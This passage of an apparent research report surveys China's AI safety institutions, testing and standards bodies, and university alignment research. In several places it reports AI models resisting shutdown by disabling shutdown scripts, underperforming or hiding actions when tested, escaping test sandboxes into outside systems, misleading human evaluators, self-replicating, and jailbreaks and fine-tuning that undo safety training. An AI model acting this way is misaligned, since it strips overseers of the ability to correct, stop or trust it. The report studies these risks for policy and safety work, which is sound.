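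CnAISDA has no confirmed role in these talks. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan expects government departments to lead the Chinese side. His main candidates are the National Development and Reform Commission and the foreign ministry's arms control department, and he notes that a vice minister of finance reportedly helped set up the dialogue. If the commission leads, CnAISDA may have an indirect route into the talks, because a commission official publicly confirmed the government's support for the association.

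The incident channel could offer CnAISDA a more practical role. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation* reports that Triolo thinks the channel would probably need technical staff, who could work through existing safety institutions or new regulators. CnAISDA would be a natural choice if it had such staff, but CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory would currently be better able to do the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* says the two countries need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action. Without them, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". CnAISDA's members can evaluate models, but the network has no known authority to act on the results.

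Its leading figures may have more influence through unofficial talks. Fu's centre at Tsinghua has held 14 rounds of dialogue on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). On 12 May 2026, just before the Beijing summit, the centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, proposed technical exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about AI incidents, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Both ideas later became part of the official agenda.

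That doesn't mean the centre put them there. Two days before Xiao's proposals, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a communication channel on AI, and Bessent focused on it in his preparatory meetings. The overlap is better evidence that Tsinghua's experts and the two governments had similar ideas.

### A voice abroad or influence at home?

Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA serves mainly to represent China in international discussions, but also gives experts who worry about catastrophic risks a stronger position in Chinese policy debates. Both can be true, because a government might create an organisation for diplomatic reasons and later start to take its advice.

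Much of the evidence from 2026 supports the first account. CnAISDA's known event that year was an international meeting, and Tsinghua describes the network as a platform for dialogue between China and foreign safety institutes. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

There was also little sign that these concerns had changed the behaviour of Chinese developers. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the 2026 World AI Conference, found that frontier laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of following government rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. His contacts close to the regulators described safety in terms of security and control over information. This is second-hand evidence from unnamed people, but it is consistent with the vague wording of the company commitments.

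Recent moves by China's leadership lend support to the second account. In July 2026 Xi gave his first keynote speech at the conference and made AI safety one of its two main themes. Triolo, who attended, considered Xi's remarks groundbreaking and saw a maturing network of safety institutions that includes CnAISDA. According to headlines from Concordia AI, in September China's AI regulator raised loss of control as a risk and TC260 published a new version of its safety framework. Graylin's view that regulators care mainly about content may therefore be partly out of date.

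None of this shows that CnAISDA caused the change. Mythos had alarmed officials in Beijing, and China's leaders can hear about AI risks from other people. In April 2025, the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. The expert who briefed it was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not one of CnAISDA's eight listed members. Three months later, Zheng publicly warned that AI systems in charge of their own training could exceed human control.

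The case for domestic influence is stronger for Yao, Xue and Fu personally than for CnAISDA as an organisation. All three had access to officials before the association existed, so it is hard to know how much it has added. AI Frontiers suggests that a larger domestic role for CnAISDA would be stronger evidence that China's leaders are focusing on frontier risks. That role was apparently still unsettled in July 2026, when the guests at CnAISDA's evening meeting discussed what AI safety research institutions should do.

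## Government testing and standards bodies and the Beijing safety institute

CnAISDA has no testers of its own, but its member CAICT has run regular safety tests on AI models since 2024. Because CAICT is part of the industry ministry, its results are the closest thing China has to official test results. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, sets out what developers should do about AI risks. Unlike CAICT and TC260, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which Zeng Yi heads, works mainly on AI safety.

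### How CAICT's assessments work

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and recruits companies through the industry alliance it manages. ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a 2025 review of three Chinese safety benchmarks, singled out CAICT's for its regular updates, with new results every quarter.

CAICT's assessments are voluntary. In early 2026 it invited Chinese companies to register for the year's first batch. It planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI. A certificate is useful in marketing, so companies that expect to do well have the most reason to register. It is unconfirmed whether a company can keep a bad result out of the published figures, or what CAICT published after the summer tests.

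Besides dangerous models, the 2026 assessments cover the safety of coding models, AI smartphones and the platforms companies use to develop models. Others appear to measure how well AI agents automate security work and how much coding AI can do by itself. An agent that scores well at automating security work may be a good product, but the score is not evidence that people can control the agent.

### What the tests found

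The table shows the results for which details are available.

| Round | What CAICT tested | Main published result |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | Nine models that handle several types of input, such as text and images, and seven language models, under attacks such as malicious instructions | Scores without company names |
| First quarter of 2025 | Hallucination, meaning false or invented statements | A hallucination rate above 10% for all 15 models in the figures CAICT later reprinted |
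| July 2025 | 15 open-source coding models | One model with "controllable" risk, three with low risk, nine with medium risk and two with high risk |
| First quarter of 2026 | AI agents that run on users' own devices | Little harmful content, but many systems did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks |

The coding round is the most informative about severe risks. It covered nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. When non-experts asked for attack code in ordinary language, they got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced tricks to bypass their safeguards. When testers asked the models to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, they resisted only 53.7% of the time. These figures come from *AI Safety in China #24*.

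CAICT's results are evidence of weak safeguards, but they don't establish how much the models help an attacker. A novice might find similar code with a search engine, and code that works in a test may fail against a well-defended company. Shanghai AI Laboratory's later cyber tests come closer to measuring how much models help because agents had to break into simulated machines, while CAICT's tests are better at measuring whether a model will comply with harmful requests.

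Other results are harder to interpret because CAICT leaves out the model's name or the starting point. It reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to induce it, which could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of "content security risk". This finding concerns *anquan* in the sense of content control and has little to do with loss of control.

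The published tests became narrower after the first year. The original benchmark included topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the results published in 2025 covered only hallucination and coding models.

On 10 February 2026 CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, whose stated scope reversed this trend. A new "frontier safety" section covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT also added tests for agents and for sectors such as energy, finance and transport. However, the test categories it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of this list, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. It is unconfirmed whether CAICT has since published a loss-of-control result for any model.

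### Why CAICT gives loss of control a medium-to-low priority

CAICT explained its priorities in a 58-page AI safety report published on 24 November 2025. It ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the relevant technology is. Severe risks that are likely and already present in current systems get high priority, though CAICT gives no examples. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority, because the harm is relatively low but the leaks are likely and the technology is mature.

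CAICT gives loss of control a medium-to-low priority. It considers the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and it thinks the technology is immature. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

This ranking makes sense for a ministry institute deciding which products to inspect this year, but it is less convincing as a ranking of how much each risk matters. Suppose, for illustration, that data leaks have a 50% chance of causing one unit of harm in a year, while loss of control has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a million units. Expected harm would be half a unit from leaks and 100 units from loss of control. To rank leaks higher, CAICT must think loss of control is far less likely than in this example, or give a lot of weight to whether a risk has already appeared.

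Waiting for a risk to appear is reasonable if people can repair the damage and learn from it. They may be unable to do so after a loss of control, so they would have to prepare beforehand. CAICT's advice to prepare partly answers this objection to waiting, but its published tests in 2025 included no such preparation.

CAICT may also think of loss of control as distant because it associates the risk with self-awareness. It divides frontier risks into "alignment resistance" and AI that becomes self-aware, and its example of the latter is AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language. Huang Tiejun's 2021 paper made a similar link, and both are open to the objection that a system may be able to evade control without being self-aware.

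Another important gap is that the report doesn't discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, even though CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, has warned about them in public. CAICT does acknowledge that Chinese evaluations focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions.

### TC260's AI safety working group

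CAICT also helps shape the standards that Chinese developers will have to meet. On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced a dedicated AI Safety Working Group (WG9). AI safety had previously belonged mainly to a group on emerging technologies that also dealt with quantum computing.

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the new group. The four vice-chairs come from government-linked technical bodies:

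- Zhang Zhen from CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team
- Wei Kai from CAICT
- Sheng Xiaobao from the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police
- Hou Yuanwei from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center

None of the five leaders represents a private AI company, and the vice-chairs give the group a strong background in cybersecurity and policing. Some members' institutions also have to follow or apply the rules the group writes. CAICT could help write a standard and then sell or award certificates for meeting it, and Zhou's laboratory builds large models that future standards may cover. This overlap gives the group technical knowledge, but also an interest in standards that its own institutions can easily meet.

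At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results. TC260's more practical list of priorities four days later included classifying AI applications by risk, assessing the maturity of organisations' security procedures, and writing standards for agents, safety guardrails, humanlike AI services and personal data. Standards for agents and guardrails could address loss of control, but the list doesn't mention it by name.

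WG9 also has to propose an overall system of AI safety standards. TC260 published the first version of that system in January 2025 to implement its 2024 Governance Framework. TC260 has revised the framework twice since then, but it is unconfirmed whether it has updated the standards system to match.

### Loss of control in the Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework lists the risks of AI and recommends technical and administrative measures against them. TC260 prepares it under the guidance of the CAC, the internet regulator. Its three annual versions describe loss of control with growing urgency.

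AI Safety in China dates the framework's first version to 9 September 2024. TC260 wrote that it could not rule out future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. Such a system might then compete with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. No earlier framework under the CAC's guidance had explicitly included such a scenario.

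Version 2.0 of the framework came out on 15 September 2025. TC260 worked on it with CNCERT, research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). TC260 added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before seeking resources and power. It also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles. According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, this principle was meant to protect human survival and development.

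The second version was also more practical. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes a shift from a static list of risks to measures for an AI system's whole life cycle. The second version also introduced a scheme for grading risks, which the Carnegie Endowment expects regulators in each sector to adapt to their needs.

On 14 September 2026, TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework at the opening of China's cybersecurity week. The drafters included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

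The biggest change is that loss of control is no longer only a scenario about future AI. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), "behaviour that deviates from expectations" is one of the safety risks inherent in AI models. To complete a task, a model might take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A separate box describes three kinds of behaviour that the industry has reported:

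- Some models kept working after users told them to stop, for example by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Models trying to improve their test results broke out of an isolated environment and entered real outside systems.

TC260 names no models. The last description closely matches an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. The evidence in the box is therefore second-hand and may come largely from foreign models. Even so, that evidence is hard to reconcile with CAICT's view ten months earlier that loss of control was unlikely in the near term. An agent that escapes from a test is still far from a system that people can't shut down, but it is a step in that direction.

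TC260 also writes in the preface that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate. It says the possibility that AI's speed and direction will exceed people's ability to predict and control it "needs attention and vigilance". The framework calls for monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI under human control at all times, and for research into common rules on catastrophic risks.

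Alongside these warnings, TC260 describes promoting AI innovation as the most important task. It also counts foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk inherent in AI, in the same chapter as models that deceive their testers. These controls are a real problem for a Chinese developer that can't buy enough chips, and the term *anquan* is broad enough to include them, but an English-speaking safety researcher would not call them a safety risk.

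TC260 also acknowledges a weakness of open-weight models: users can remove or weaken the safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy.

OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, describes an appendix with more specific practical advice for agents. The appendix recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, having people approve high-risk actions, and having operators cancel an agent's access rights when they retire it. These measures would limit the damage a misbehaving agent could do, even if nobody knew why it was misbehaving.

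### What is voluntary and what binds

In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes the Governance Framework as guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Companies might therefore follow it even though it is not law. The CAC has issued few binding rules since its measures on generative AI, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC instead uses TC260's annual updates to maintain its influence.

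| Instrument | Status |
|---|---|
| CAICT's safety assessments | Voluntary |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Voluntary, but regulators may use it as a yardstick |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Government policy document |
| AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law | Law, but with no new duties for AI developers |
| National standard on agent safety | Mandatory once finished; still a draft in September 2026 |
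| CAC review of generative AI offered to the public | Mandatory |

The CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026. The Straits Times reports that they "require" developers to become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that they name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Mondaq's legal analysis *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* calls the guidelines a policy document. They are a strong sign of what regulators want, but an agent developer that ignored them would not necessarily be breaking the law.

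The planned national standard could change this. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said it would be the world's first mandatory standard for agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Its effect on loss-of-control risk will depend on which tests it requires and what happens to agents that fail. TC260 has also published guidance on classifying and responding to AI emergencies, but according to AI Safety in China, it doesn't explicitly address frontier risks.

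The main binding check is the CAC's review before a company offers generative AI to the Chinese public. The review applies to the product people in China use, which may differ from the model researchers elsewhere can download. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* compared the CAC-approved versions of four Chinese models with less censored versions on Hugging Face. A company can thus satisfy the regulator by filtering its chatbot while the underlying model remains available without the filter.

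Chinese rules on frontier models do not require regular red-teaming. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, says the rules depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reports to the government. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council explicit authority, under strict conditions, to suspend the development or deployment of an AI system that poses an extreme risk. This authority would cover dangerous models still in the laboratory, which a review of public products might miss.

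### The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance

Beijing-AISI opened in September 2024 with the backing of the Beijing municipal government. Its dean, Zeng Yi, is also a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The institute's budget, number of staff and share of funding from the city are unconfirmed.

The institute's mission includes safety evaluation, but which models it has tested and what it found are unconfirmed. One known tool checks the security of OpenClaw, the AI agent that prompted a series of official warnings in early 2026. Elsewhere, CAICT and two universities disclosed and repaired a flaw in OpenClaw, and Tsinghua and Ant Group designed a security framework for it. The audit tool is evidence that the institute does some technical work, but does not establish how extensive or unusual that work is.

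Zeng is better known for his part in international discussions. In November 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, with contributions from about 40 experts. They warned that AI could threaten human survival and proposed that countries share early warnings and testing tools through a system centred on the United Nations. They also said governments should be able to suspend dangerous experiments and halt the deployment of models in an emergency.

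The CAC organises the conference, so the report may have reached China's most important AI regulator. However, the official summaries of the main sessions hardly mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. *AI Safety in China #24* identifies Zeng by his post at the Academy of Sciences, so it would be wrong to count the report as the institute's own work.

Zeng spoke as the institute's dean at another World Internet Conference event in July 2026. According to Global Times, he warned that rich countries are much better prepared for AI risks than others and again argued that the United Nations should have a central role. CnAISDA took a similar position in Paris.

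### How much testing outsiders can see

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, published a count of safety results for 857 Chinese model releases. The releases came from nine companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and dated from 2021 to 15 September 2026. Only 31 of them, or 3.6%, had a published safety result for that specific model. The Indian Express reports that nine of the 31 had one by launch.

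The researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models and recorded when each became public and on what terms. They then searched model cards (documents that describe a model), launch notes and technical reports for safety results, counting only numbers or substantive findings on topics such as harmful output, privacy, resistance to attacks or dangerous capabilities. A company's general statement that it had tested its model did not count. DeepSeek, for instance, says in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but such a statement gives outsiders no result to check.

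The 3.6% figure covers only what the companies published, so it doesn't measure how many models they tested privately. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. Another 13 count toward neither figure, perhaps because their documents contained only general claims.

The method also makes the percentage look low. SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes or versions, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). If a company released a model in eight sizes and published results for one, it would score 12.5%, even if all eight behaved almost identically. Companies also divide and name their releases differently, and SemiAnalysis warns against using the figures to rank them. The count has no American equivalent, so it can't show whether Chinese companies publish less than their American competitors.

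SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding depends less on how one counts versions. The Governance Framework also does not impose mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities.

CAICT's tests do little to fill this gap. Most of its published results are anonymous, so outsiders can't match them to particular releases. Even if CAICT had named all 15 models in its 2025 coding round, and none were among SemiAnalysis's 31, the total would rise only to 46, or 5.4%. Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk reports are more useful here because they name the models.

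Anonymity may encourage companies to cooperate with CAICT, but models can be tested without it. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, and the finding became public under the model's name. In October, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua, tested a new DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's public service, without funding or special access from the company.

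Fangcun found that the DeepSeek model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after being warned that it was about to be switched off. The rate fell to 2% when the model was explicitly told to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. But users know which model the result applies to, and DeepSeek and other researchers can try to reproduce it.

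## University research groups

University groups write a large part of China's frontier safety research, usually by studying models that companies have released. Concordia AI's database holds more than 700 technical papers that Chinese authors published between April 2023 and November 2025, according to the AI Safety in China newsletter (*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). That averages about 22 a month, compared with nearly 15 a month in the half-year to May 2024, so output has grown. The universities' exact share is unconfirmed because companies, state laboratories and ministry institutes also publish. Peking University, Tsinghua, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong are among the most active, and Zhejiang University also appears often in the newsletter's lists of new papers.

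### Safe RLHF at Peking University

Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University works on alignment and is best known for its method Safe RLHF. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) aims to fix a weakness of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare two answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. But a single comparison mixes helpfulness with safety. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the request better and a refusal is safer, so two careful people may choose differently.

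Dai and colleagues asked workers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, as several of the researchers had done for *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier collection of labelled answers. Workers first checked each answer against 14 kinds of harm, ranging from hate speech and terrorism to "Controversial Topics, Politics", and marked it safe only if it raised none. They then ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Workers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they had to give a single overall preference.

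The helpfulness rankings train a *reward model*, which gives each answer *y* to a question *x* a score *R*(*x*, *y*). The bigger the gap between two scores, the more likely workers should be to prefer the higher-scoring answer, with a probability of about 88% for a gap of two points. The harmlessness rankings train a *cost model* in a similar way, but with an extra term that uses the safe and unsafe labels, so a positive cost *C*(*x*, *y*) means the answer is harmful and a negative cost means it is harmless.

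Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

maximise E[*R*(*x*, *y*)] subject to E[*C*(*x*, *y*)] + *d* ≤ 0

E is the average over questions and the model's answers, and *d* is a safety margin. The model should be as helpful as possible while its average cost stays at or below −*d*. The team set *d* to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the next two, which made the limit stricter.

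To enforce the limit, the team turned it into a penalty whose weight changes during training. If *H*(θ) is the average reward of a model with parameters θ, and *K*(θ) is its average cost plus *d*, the problem becomes:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of [−*H*(θ) + λ*K*(θ)]

The weight λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, sets how heavily training penalizes harm. The training program keeps updating it with the rule ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · *K*, where α controls the speed and *K* is how many points the model is over the harm limit (negative if it is under). Suppose λ is 1 and α is 0.04, as in the later rounds. If the model is two points over the limit, λ rises to about 1.08, and the penalty for harmful answers increases. If it is two points under, λ falls to about 0.92, and training puts more weight on helpfulness.

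The team started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. On the team's own test questions, human raters judged 53.08% of its answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of Safe RLHF. They also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness, which by the usual Elo formula means they would prefer its answers about 89% of the time. Dai and colleagues also compared their method with seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness for the other, and GPT-4 rated even the moderate ones below Safe RLHF.

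The Safe RLHF results are good evidence that the method worked on a small model in 2023, but the test questions covered the same 14 kinds of harm as the training and included some of the attacks the team had collected during the project. The model might do worse against new attacks. The experiments also covered only single questions and answers, not longer conversations. Safe RLHF is alignment research, but it did not test for loss of control, since most of the 14 categories concern harmful content and none covers deceiving the model's overseers or resisting shutdown.

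Limiting the average cost can also allow some harmful answers. If 90 harmless answers each have a cost of −1 and ten harmful ones each have a cost of +5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero.

### What came after Safe RLHF

No single method appears to have replaced Safe RLHF, but researchers have since changed nearly every part of it. Safe RLHF limits a model's average cost (its harmfulness score), so a model can meet the limit while still giving some harmful answers. Two newer methods address this problem. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model is safe, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes both and introduces LARA, which balances reward against cost while the model is writing its answer. LARA avoids retraining because it doesn't change the model's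 parameters, but an open-weight model would lose the protection if someone ran it without LARA.

Other researchers simplified the training. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) and SafeDPO, a 2025 method, train models directly on pairs of answers, avoiding much of the complexity of reinforcement learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier that changes during training. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later dataset paper, still used the multiplier from the original design, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applied it to models that handle images as well as text.

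### Why fine-tuned models drift back

All versions of Safe RLHF that change a model's parameters rely on *fine-tuning*, further training on a relatively small set of examples. It follows *pre-training*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Yang's group later studied how long the effects of fine-tuning last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are "elastic", meaning they tend to return to their pre-trained behaviour under further fine-tuning.

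Their argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. A program that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits by giving likely words short codes. A word with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a word with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a word with probability 1/32 takes five. Training a model to predict its data better is therefore equivalent to training it to compress the data better.

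A model has limited capacity, so it can't compress everything perfectly. Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree in which every path is a possible answer. They assume that a model captures only the upper layers of the tree, and that larger models capture more layers. When a model compresses several datasets together, each affects the result in proportion to its size. If the pre-training data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the alignment data have only about 0.1% of the influence.

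Ji and colleagues then add a small third dataset, which stands for later fine-tuning, and work out how much it disturbs the other two. Let *k* be the size of the pre-training data divided by the size of the alignment data, and *l* the size of the new data divided by the size of the alignment data. With γ₁ and γ₂ as measures of how well the model compresses the pre-training and alignment data, their main theorem is:

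dγ₂/d*l* = Θ(*k* · dγ₁/d*l*)

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor", so new training changes the model's fit to the alignment data about *k* times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. If *k* is 1,000, a little fine-tuning could undo much of a model's alignment while barely changing its general knowledge. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The larger dataset acts like the stiffer spring, which stretches much less under the same pull.

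The theorem needs generous assumptions. It assumes the model learns all the data at once, but real training goes through the data in order, and the most recent examples may count for more than their number suggests. It also requires the probabilities in every dataset to follow the same heavy-tailed curve, which Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory. The 2024 text is also inconsistent about γ. In its formula, a higher γ means better compression, but the discussion treats a higher γ as worse. The factor *k* could still hold after a correction, but whether new training worsens the fit to both datasets depends on which reading is right. Because of these problems, the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

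### The experiments on elasticity

The first experiment tested whether it is easier to move a model back towards its pre-trained state than away from it. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets (general instructions, truthful answers and safe answers) and saved a version after each third of training. Each version then answered a new set of questions. The team trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones (forward) and later versions on the answers of earlier ones (backward), and compared the *training loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training examples.

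Backward training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. The table gives the nine that used the first and last versions.

| Dataset | Model | Backward loss | Forward loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Llama 2 7B | 0.1666 | 0.2346 | −29% |
| General instructions | Llama 2 13B | 0.1835 | 0.2345 | −22% |
| General instructions | Llama 3 8B | 0.2341 | 0.2589 | −10% |
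| Truthful answers | Llama 2 7B | 0.2011 | 0.2542 | −21% |
| Truthful answers | Llama 2 13B | 0.1825 | 0.2429 | −25% |
| Truthful answers | Llama 3 8B | 0.2393 | 0.2898 | −17% |
| Safe answers | Llama 2 7B | 0.2845 | 0.2883 | −1% |
| Safe answers | Llama 2 13B | 0.2464 | 0.2606 | −5% |
| Safe answers | Llama 3 8B | 0.2277 | 0.2709 | −16% |

The consistency is impressive, but some gaps are tiny. The smallest of the 27 was 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the results have no error ranges. The two directions also train on different answers, so the loss might be lower simply because the earlier versions wrote more predictable ones.

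The second experiment is closer to what an attacker would do. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. In one task, the good examples were positive film reviews and the bad ones negative reviews. In the other, they were safe and unsafe answers to questions, and the team scored the results with the cost model from Safe RLHF.

Models with more good training started better but declined faster once they were trained on bad examples, and ended up worse than models that had less of it. A higher starting point would explain a longer fall but not a lower finish, so this result supports the theory better than the first experiment does. The decline then slowed. Ji and colleagues interpret the fast part as a rebound towards pre-trained behaviour and the slow part as resistance to moving beyond it.

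The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models (among those with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same general pattern. In the film review task, the pattern persisted when the team trained on bad examples before good ones. Models therefore seem to lose whatever a small amount of recent training has taught them, whether good or bad.

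All these models are small or old by today's standards. Because of the cost, Ji and colleagues did not test elasticity from the start of pre-training to the end of alignment. They also did not establish how much pre-training it takes before elasticity appears.

If elasticity increases with model size, the problem is particularly serious for open-weight models, because a few hundred examples might be enough to undo expensive safety training.

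Chinese researchers have since tried several remedies. In 2025 a team from Peking University and Tsinghua proposed using irreversible operations to erase dangerous knowledge from a model's internal signals. AI Safety in China describes the knowledge as impossible to recover even through retraining. The team tested the method on school science questions and on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, where it did better than other methods, but no benchmark can rule out that some form of retraining would recover the knowledge. A team at South China University of Technology trained models to give harmless but irrelevant answers to dangerous requests, such as coffee instructions for someone who asks about a bomb. Malicious fine-tuning then damages the model's ability to follow any instruction.

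Peking University's newest relevant paper, from March 2026, is *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*. Judging by the title, some safeguards lie dormant after later training, which would make them easier to restore than the spring comparison suggests. AI Safety in China credits the paper to the university and unnamed partners, so it may not come from Yang's group.

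### Tsinghua

Huang Minlie, who leads a research group at Tsinghua, co-wrote *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with researchers including Jacob Steinhardt and Samuel Bowman. The paper raises a different problem for methods like Safe RLHF. If models learn to mislead the people who judge their answers, as the title states, better human labels won't necessarily produce a better model. A reward model would learn the judges' mistakes, and the language model would learn to exploit them. Huang also co-wrote *Safe Unlearning* (2024), which presents a defence against *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Ji and colleagues cite both papers.

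Zhu Jun leads another group at Tsinghua. Its recent frontier safety papers and funders are unconfirmed, as are the papers and funders of Huang's group for 2025 and 2026.

Researchers across the university have continued to publish on the subject, often with companies. In September 2025, with the developer 01.AI and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, they released SafeSearch, an automated way to attack AI agents that search the web. A February 2026 paper with Tencent covers safety risks that arise during a model's training. It usefully complements most Chinese tests, which examine finished models.

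Zhang Yaqin, a chair professor at Tsinghua, thinks fully autonomous and adaptable AGI is 15 to 20 years away. But in a lecture published in March 2026, he said the threat of people misusing AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had risen from "low" to "medium", according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

### Fudan's self-replication claim

Fudan University's best-known safety result comes from a team around Yang Min, the dean of its computer science department. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI systems could make working copies of themselves when told to do so. The system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten trials and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in nine of ten. Neither refused in any trial. The rates are rough because each system had only ten trials.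 Five successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 20% to 80%.

The claim attracted a lot of attention because OpenAI and Google had recently rated this risk as very low for their own, stronger models. The news site Space.com covered it under the headline *AI can now replicate itself* and called it "a milestone that has experts terrified". A web page about the research, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, collects reactions from scientists, but it seems to have selected favourable ones.

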